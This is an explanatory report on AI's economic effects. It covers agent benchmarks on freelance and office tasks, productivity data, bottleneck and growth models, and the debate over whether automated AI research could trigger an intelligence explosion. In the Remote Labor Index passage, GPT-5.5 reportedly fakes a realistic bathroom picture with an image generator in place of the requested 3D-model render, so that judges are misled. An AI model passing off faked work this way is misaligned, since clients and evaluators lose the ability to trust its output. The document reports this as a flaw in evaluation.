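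Records of AI use aren't a good substitute. VibecodedThis reports that Amazon closed an internal ranking of staff by token use because employees were gaming it.

Reports of time saved can also leave out work that someone else has to do. In a survey for PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6% of digital freelancers said that clients had asked them to fix or finish something AI had produced. The clients may have counted the AI's first draft as time saved.

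### Freelance projects done by AI alone

Another approach is to give an agent a whole job and ask whether a customer would pay for the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with 240 real freelance projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For each project, three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

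The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The top score rose to 15.8% in July 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and 41.3% in November with Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 came second on the November leaderboard with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af*. Fable 5.2 passed about 99 projects. Given the number of projects tested, chance could move its score by about six points either way, which is too little to explain its 20-point lead.

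Better models and changes to the test both contributed to the rise. At launch, agents could spend at most $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The testers had also added a second agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. These changes make the test more realistic, but they make the early scores look worse by comparison.

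Human judges are expensive, so the testers tried an AI judge. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. One submission shows how such errors can happen. A client had asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and used an image generator to fake a realistic picture. The picture looks convincing, so a judge would have to open the 3D file to see the problem.

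Agents do worse on METR's tasks the longer those tasks take people, but this pattern doesn't hold for freelance projects. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. So a time horizon of 16 hours in programming can't be used to predict which freelance projects an agent will complete successfully.

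The Center for AI Safety says the best score is doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The score can't keep doubling for long, because two more doublings would take it to 165%. The test also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or that last for months. A client who uses an agent still has to check whether each result is among the 41% that are good enough.

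### Office tasks judged by experts

Agents had much better results on *GDPval*, a test of office work published in the same month. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI, which created the test, claimed that GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 71% that December.

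Most of the difference between almost half and 2.5% probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of reports, spreadsheets and presentations, and each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files. Many of the freelance projects require visual precision across several files, for example when a house has to look consistent from every side. GDPval also mostly leaves out the work of finding out what the boss wants, which can be a large part of an office job.

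Newer GDPval results often compare models only with each other, not with professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses 220 of the GDPval tasks and turns blind comparisons between models into Elo ratings. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap implies Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped working too early.

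Agents' Last Exam uses professional tasks with results that people can verify, so scoring doesn't depend on opinions. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a version with 122 tasks, in which Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9% passed. Its average score is higher, at 77.4%, presumably because partly correct work earns some credit. Neither number shows whether an employee could finish such work quickly or would have to start again.

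### How the gain depends on the work

The gain in programming depends heavily on the age of the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the estimated gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which experienced programmers worked on old and complicated projects. The company's newer projects also used more modern programming tools, so age may not fully explain the difference.

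A reasonable estimate for early 2026 is that AI helped programmers at companies with generous AI budgets produce 20% to 50% more pull requests, with larger gains on new code. The increase in finished software is probably smaller. The agents of late 2026 are stronger, so the current gain may be higher, but these studies can't show by how much.

There is less evidence about other office work. Most of the earlier studies that Demirer and colleagues cite, in software and elsewhere, found gains of 15% to 50% on particular tasks. Many of them tested chatbots, not agents. An average gain would mean little for whole projects done by AI alone, because the results depend so much on the type of project. According to Welingelichte Kringen, agents do best at sound effects, logos, reports and collecting data, and worst at projects such as 3D models of buildings.

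### Does any study measure overnight work?

None of these studies isolates what a company gains by leaving agents to work unattended overnight. The closest estimate is from Demirer and colleagues, who found a 34% increase in commits from agents that work alone. But these agents can also work alone during the day, and Demirer and colleagues didn't separate day from night. The increase was 85% in the first ten weeks and then fell, probably because people had been trying out the new tool. Among the most active developers, it was only 7%.

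At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The increase could come from agents running at night, people working late to keep up with them, or both. In the Remote Labor Index, agents work alone for up to 24 hours, but the testers haven't compared the results with those from a shorter limit.

A company could measure the effect directly by choosing at random which nights each team may leave agents running. It would then compare how much finished work the teams had accepted a few weeks later and how many hours they had spent checking and repairing it. The count should include work that people did themselves, because a team might save its easiest tasks for the agents.

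## Why faster tasks do not add up to an equally faster economy

Leaving agents to work overnight speeds up only the tasks they can do. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl similarly argued that on a machine with many processors, the steps that can't run in parallel limit the speed of the whole program. The resulting formula, Amdahl's law, also applies to companies and economies.

### The bottleneck formula

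Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. Then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The total speed-up of a job is its old working time divided by its new working time. If half of a job becomes ten times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, so it is only 1.8 times faster overall. If 90% of the job becomes ten times faster, the total speed-up is 5.3 times. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the remaining 10% would take as long as before, so the total speed-up would be 10 times.

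When AI speeds up only one part of a job, the other parts still take as long as before. This could explain why AI tools that work alongside developers on GitHub raised commits to about 2.5 times their earlier level but releases to only 1.3 times. The two figures are consistent if writing code used to be about two fifths of the work behind a release.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But when AI makes coding faster, people write more code, including some that wasn't worth writing before. The formula therefore underestimates AI's value, but only if the extra code is useful.

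### The cautious estimate

When AI affects only a small part of the economy, the formula becomes simpler. The total gain is roughly the share of work affected multiplied by the fraction of its cost that AI saves. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, used this approach in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. He multiplied four numbers:

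- AI can help with about 20% of work, weighted by wages.
- Companies will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years.
- AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of those tasks.
- Labour makes up about 57% of their total cost.

The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7%. Acemoglu then lowered it to about 0.55%, because the experiments behind the 27% involved tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn. He still gave that estimate in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

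Some of these inputs now look too low. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and AI has become much cheaper since. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold each year since 2023. The saving per task is more disputed. adhikars11 (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's calculation with one by Anthropic and attributes the entire gap between them to this input. Acemoglu took his figure from controlled experiments, while Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in its conversations would take people. The experiments are more trustworthy, but most tested older models.

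If companies found AI worthwhile for 80% of the exposed work and saved half its labour cost, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 4.6%. If AI could also help with half of all work instead of a fifth, the gain would be 11%, or about 1.1% a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024, estimated 0.7 percentage points a year. Gains as large as these higher estimates would be a big change for a rich country, but far from an economic explosion. The estimates also leave out new products and faster research, which could matter more than doing today's tasks at lower cost.

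### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine whether the world economy could grow about ten times as fast as it does today if AI could do nearly all the work that people do.

Investment has diminishing returns because it adds machines but not workers. In a standard growth model, doubling the capital stock raises output by only about 27%, while doubling both capital and the workforce doubles output. If AI could replace human workers, companies could expand the workforce by buying chips, and part of the extra output would pay for more chips. Some of the AI workers could do research, which would make all the others more productive. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) simulates a similar loop, in which investment in compute automates more tasks and the extra output pays for more compute.

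The last tasks matter most. Suppose AI makes every task it takes over 100 times faster. The bottleneck formula then gives these results:

| Share of work AI takes over | Total speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

If AI took over another 1% of the work each year, the final year alone would double output. So the effect of partial automation on growth is a poor predictor of the effect of full automation.

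Slow automation could still prevent explosive growth. If output rises a hundredfold over 20 years, it grows 26% a year, but if the same rise takes a century, it grows only 4.7% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the transition would be this slow only if the AI that can do everything needed far more compute and data than the AI that first speeds up growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough.

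### Weak links

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti agree that full automation could make growth explode, but they expect the last human tasks to hold it back for decades. They treat the economy as a chain limited by its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

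How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. Tea and coffee have a high elasticity for most drinkers. Engines and wheels have a very low one, because a car with eight wheels and no engine is useless. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if AI multiplies the output of some tasks by k, and those tasks account for a share s of all costs, total output rises by a factor of

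((1 − s) + s × k^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1/2, both exponents are −1 and this becomes the bottleneck formula. A lower σ gives a smaller gain. When σ is 1 or more, making a single task infinitely productive would make total output infinite, which is wrong for most tasks.

Jones and Tonetti use the model to ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

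| σ | Gain from perfecting software (2% of GDP) | Gain from perfecting half of all labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

They prefer a σ of 0.3, so their own estimates are near the top row. But "nothing else changed" is a strong assumption, because it means that the people who used to do the automated tasks don't move to the remaining ones and that nobody finds new uses for unlimited free software. If either happened, the gain would be larger.

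The full model lets automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. In one scenario, machines keep improving as fast as they have across American private business since 1950. Growth then reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the other scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite by about 2060. Real income can't be infinite, so some shortage outside the model would stop this growth earlier.

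Even the second scenario would end differently if people always had to do 5% of the tasks. Perfecting the other 95% would multiply output by 20 at a σ of 0.5, but by only 3.6 at a σ of 0.3. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

The estimates behind these scenarios are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated each one over the decades. Using its answers, they estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

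The results also seem to vary between drafts. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper's prediction that output will be 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, cites growth of 13% in 2040 for the fastest scenario but expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider possible. The main disagreement is about how soon automation will come. A combine harvester can't learn to do a farmer's accounts, but an AI that could learn any job might take over the last tasks much sooner than we would expect from past machines.

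### Tools compared with agents

In a model from the research organisation RAND, AI's effect on the economy depends heavily on whether it replaces people. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers 10% to 90% more productive but can't work alone. In "Agent World", it can replace any worker or researcher, so the effective workforce is L + ωN, where L is the number of people, N is the number of agents and ω is the number of people whose work each agent can do, from 1 to 10.

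Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. Growth averaged 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% with tools and 5.8% with agents. A few runs with enormous growth raise the average for agents, and the median is 4.6%. At the median rates, the economy with agents would be about 1.7 times as large as the one with tools by 2045, compared with Sytsma's average of 3.6 times.

The gains were marginal when agents made up 10% to 50% of researchers. If the share was above 90%, by 2045 the economy with agents was growing over 15 percentage points a year faster than the one with tools.

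Much of this difference follows from the assumptions. Adding ωN to L makes agents perfect substitutes for people, so no task needs a human and there are no weak links. The model also assumes that developers solve the safety problems, and it includes no explicit limit on the number of agents from electricity supply. The most important uncertain input is how many agents a given amount of compute can run, and Sytsma's lowest and highest values for it differ by a factor of 1,000. He presents the results as an upper bound. Agents in late 2026 are somewhere between the two worlds, since they can finish some projects alone but still need people to check which ones they finished properly.

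### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even agents that could do every job would take time to spread. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing applications and getting people to adopt them. Each takes time, and speeding up the first doesn't automatically speed up the others. A laboratory might take a few months to train a model that reads medical scans. A company then has to turn it into a product and find out where it fails. After that, hospitals have to buy it, change how their staff work and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

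Electric power spread through factories in a similar way. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work.

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, AI can do some of the work of its own adoption. Agents can connect themselves to a company's records or, as at Bun, translate a large program in 11 days. An agent that uses the same email and software as an employee may not require much reorganisation. New companies could also rely on agents from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Genewein and colleagues add that the tasks AI can't do would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

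This argument is convincing for work that people already do on computers, especially when software can check the result. It is much weaker for surgery or approving a bridge, where mistakes can kill people and someone has to take legal responsibility.

### Output, adoption, profits and jobs in 2026

American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but AI can't be the whole reason. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. ChatGPT appeared only three years after the faster growth began. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly figures are erratic. Over the full year it rose 2.1%, slightly less than the average since 2019, so there is no clear acceleration yet.

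Revised data account for some of the improvement in productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but not its figures for output. This revision and growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

Economists disagreed about what the revisions meant. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford saw a productivity take-off, partly because the economy had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025 instead of the 584,000 first reported. According to Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation data, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Alex Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's effects weren't yet visible in national data, but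 changed his mind after the revisions. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that heavy spending on AI infrastructure could also explain the growth in output, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

AI adoption is growing steadily but not explosively. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey data cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, the share would take about ten more years to reach 80%.

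Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because larger firms use AI more. In a survey of executives that the economist Nick Bloom presented at Princeton (2026), 78% of firms used AI, but 91% reported no effect on productivity in the previous three years. On average, the executives thought AI had added 0.24% to sales over that time and expected it to add 2.25% over the next three.

Among companies with over $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

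The clearest sign of AI in the job market is among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had 19% lower employment than their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. Companies may also have hired fewer beginners for other reasons, such as overhiring after the pandemic. Workers' share of economic output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Widespread replacement of workers by AI would lower this share, but the share was falling long before language models existed.

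So far, these data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than they fit a sudden transformation. They are weaker evidence about what comes next, because almost all of them predate the agents of November 2026. If agents can do much of the work of adoption, companies that use them heavily should soon begin to earn higher profits, as well as write more code, than similar companies that use them less.

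### Which bottlenecks would superintelligence remove?

An ASI that exceeded humans in all ways would remove every bottleneck caused by a lack of human skill. It would review code better than the best programmer and choose which matrix to invert better than the best scientist. People might still insist on checking its work, but that delay would come from their distrust, not from any limit on the AI's ability.

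Experiments would still take time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those years are clinical trials. If an ASI did everything else instantly, the drug would still take six years, which is only about 1.7 times as fast. But better choices could make each trial more useful. If one drug in ten succeeds today and an ASI raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Genewein and colleagues caution that an ASI wouldn't be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing.

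Construction would also be slow at first. An ASI could design a better power station in minutes, but someone would have to mine the materials, make the parts and pour the concrete. Robots could eventually do this faster than people, working day and night, but companies would first have to build the robots and the factories that make them. An AI that lacked human physical skills would leave even more of these tasks to people. Jones and Tonetti write that people will probably still do some jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building, for decades.

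Laws are a different kind of limit because people can change them. An ASI could fill in a permit application at once, but a 60-day public consultation would still take 60 days unless lawmakers shortened it. They might shorten it if the benefits were obvious, or add restrictions if the technology frightened voters.

Some people will prefer humans for certain tasks no matter how capable AI becomes. Chess programs have been better than any person for decades, yet people still watch human champions. Jones and Tonetti also list professional sport and running a kindergarten classroom among the tasks likely to stay human. As AI made other goods cheaper, these services would take up a growing share of spending, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. That could hold down GDP growth without slowing technology, whereas a two-year wait for a new chip factory would delay the production of better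 chips.

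## The argument that AI research could speed itself up

Researchers do nearly all AI research on computers, so it may be slowed less by physical bottlenecks than medicine, which needs clinical trials, or construction, which needs materials like concrete. If AI took over this work, better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it becomes an intelligence explosion if each round takes less time than the one before.

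I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Once a machine could design better machines, he wrote, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Later writers have replaced his "unquestionably" with conditions that people can test. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether better software alone could be enough, without any new chips. The argument has four premises:

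1. AI can do AI research.
2. More research effort produces better AI.
3. Each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, limits the pace.

If all four are true, progress accelerates until AI reaches ASI. Good's version leaves out the last two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck interrupts the loop.

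Software here includes algorithms, data and training methods as well as code. It matters most in the short run because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

### A model of software progress

Economists describe the loop with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth of A = E^L × A^(1 − B)

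A is the level of software, or how much useful AI work a company gets from a fixed set of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI workers. E is research effort, which depends on how many researchers there are and how good and fast they are.

L measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. If L is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

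B measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If B is 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement. If B is 0.5 and software becomes four times as good, the same effort brings only half the percentage improvement it used to.

When AI does all the research, effort grows in step with A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(L − B), so it rises over time if L is greater than B. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = L/B. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the long run, r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

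Suppose the first doubling of software takes six months and B is 0.5. If L is 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before. If L is 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Total for five doublings | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |
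| Total for ten doublings | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |

In both cases, software would have doubled twice after about a year, less than a month apart. Nobody can measure software progress that precisely, so one can hardly distinguish an explosion from a process that will fade using early data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback.

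With r at 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many would fit into seven and a half years. Real software would reach some limit first. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't become infinite in this way unless the time per cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero.

### Can AI do the research?

AI has become much better at some parts of AI research. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve another model by training it further. The best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% in August 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The 44.7% score came from Locus, a research system the company Intology built around Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 without a special harness scored 34.1%, so the improvement didn't come from better models alone.

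Clark is also one of more than 20 authors of a paper that appeared on 28 September 2026, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They expect companies to automate this work before most other jobs because it is digital, it often has clear measures of success and AI companies know it well.

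Some observers, however, see AI's use in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The company researchers can see unpublished results, but they have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

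The main doubt about automating AI research is whether AI can learn research judgement, the ability to choose which problems and ideas are worth pursuing. A research director who commits to a new training method may wait months to find out whether it was a good choice, and will make only a limited number of such choices in a career. Reinforcement learning needs many clearly graded attempts, so it is poorly suited to teaching this skill.

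Developers can use old experiments to get around part of the problem. They can ask a model which of two ideas worked better and grade its answer against the known result. Chan and colleagues say that AI systems already predict some research results more accurately than experts do. That is encouraging for ideas similar to earlier ones, but it is weaker evidence about completely new approaches, which have no old results to learn from.

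AI could also make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas. If one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works but only one in a hundred of an AI's does, the AI can find as many good ideas by testing ten times as many, but this takes ten times as much compute. Poor judgement is therefore a much bigger problem if compute is scarce.

### How much do extra researchers help?

Chan and colleagues defend the second premise by arguing that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's companies had a tenth as many researchers, so a much larger workforce should speed it up. This is reasonable, but the two effects needn't be equal in size. For example, a company that loses the only person who understands a system is harmed more than it would be helped by hiring a second.

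AI researchers may also run out of easy improvements. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that if the code that runs a model on its chips is 50% efficient, improving that code can at most double its speed. Other parts of AI software have improved many thousandfold, and nobody knows where their limits are.

The parts of the software that AI isn't improving can also limit progress. If a training run splits its compute equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them, the run will always need at least half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve whatever is holding it back.

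### Thorstad and the search for new ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion would need implausibly fast growth for an implausibly long time. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites computer chips, where maintaining the usual pace of improvement took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

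The growth model already includes this effect as B, and the chip figures are less discouraging than they look. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. Better chips did not automatically provide more chip researchers. If they had, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

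Thorstad also argues that improvements in computing don't bring equal improvements in intelligence. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in playing strength. This is a serious objection to the claim, itself unclear, that AI will keep doubling in intelligence. But the argument for an explosion doesn't require such doubling, only that better software adds enough research effort. That effort could come from running more copies of an equally intelligent model.

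Thorstad is right that acceleration isn't the default. Whether it happens depends on the size of r for AI software, and the published estimates fall on both sides of 1:

- Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish.
- Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
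- Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, according to Chan and colleagues, who call the uncertainty substantial.
- Cunningham and colleagues use a rough value of 1.

If r is equally likely to be anywhere in Davidson and Houlden's range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58% chance of being above 1.

The estimates differ so much partly because nobody outside the companies can measure software progress well. Cunningham and colleagues calculate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that software and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. They also cite an estimate that the algorithms for training the largest models improve 2.5-fold a year, which would make r about 0.8. Another estimate they cite is that all AI software together improves tenfold a year, which would make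 r about 2.1.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. The timing depends on how far r is above 1. With B at 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, the tenfold speed-up would take about 1.7 years if r was 1.9, but 6.7 years if r was 1.2.

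### The shortage of compute for experiments

The most important objection to a software-only explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. Automating research would add many researchers but no chips, and the AI researchers would also need chips to run on.

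Economists can express this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same number that determines how much weak links hold back an economy. Researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking harder if σ is high, but not if it is close to zero. In the second case, if a company had enough chips for 50 large experiments a month, a million AI researchers would have to wait for the same 50 results as a thousand people.

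*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ for leading AI companies using two models, which gave opposite answers. In the first, compute and researchers were strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion could happen without more chips. The second allowed for the fact that experiments may have to grow along with the largest AI models. Its estimate of σ was close to zero, so extra researchers alone might achieve little. Data on wages and research compute were limited, so the results don't show which model is right.

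The answer depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. They have known since 2020 that a language model's error falls predictably as they add compute, so they can train a few small models and estimate how well a larger one will do. But some ideas work only in small models or only in large ones. More research might improve predictions from small experiments, which would ease the shortage.

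AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. If half of a company's 50 monthly experiments are useless, better choices could at most double the number of useful ones. More efficient software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the company could run more of them, unless it used the savings to make its experiments larger.

Compute may matter for another reason. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past improvements in algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, an AI's capability is

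C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute for training. If T stays at 100, C can't rise above 10,000, no matter how good the algorithms become. Past software progress would then say little about what researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips, and historical estimates of r would be too optimistic.

However, the algorithms companies found may suit large models only because the companies expected to build larger ones. If they had been unable to buy more chips, they might have looked for different algorithms, and history can't show what they would have found.

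Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that an experiment could provide better evidence. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AIs as the researchers instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the compute.

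Companies could also spend their growing revenue on more chips, much as in the models of explosive economic growth. This second loop is slower than the software loop because chips and data centres take time to build, but it could keep progress accelerating if better software alone wasn't enough.

Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models can instead learn from their own attempts at tasks whose results are quick to check, including some in AI research.

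### The time it takes to train a model

A major training run can take three months or more. If each new generation of AI needs one, a company can't produce more than four generations in a year, however fast its researchers think. If each generation were twice as good as the last, AI would become 16 times as good in a year. That would be very fast, but the pace wouldn't accelerate.

Developers can shorten the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by using better algorithms to train in less time. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation, a three-month run takes about nine days on the same chips.

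Both methods have drawbacks. Further training may not fix a weakness caused by the model's basic design. A company that uses all of a tenfold gain to shorten its training run only gets a model of the same ability sooner. It would probably use part of the gain for speed and the rest for ability, so progress would be slower than if training were instantaneous. Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how far these methods can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much training time would limit progress.

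### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and colleagues have made the clearest attempt to check whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They multiply three numbers, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1:

r × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better software) > 1

They assume r is 1. For the last number they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model gains about 6.5 points when its effective compute rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points per doubling. The middle number then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

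The 15% comes from the case where r is 1, when a doubling of software has to at least double research effort to sustain the pace. A doubling of software is worth 4.5 points, and a 15% gain in research effort per point compounds to roughly a doubling.

The real gain per point seems to be well below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its technical staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If that entire gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was only twofold, each point added about 4%.

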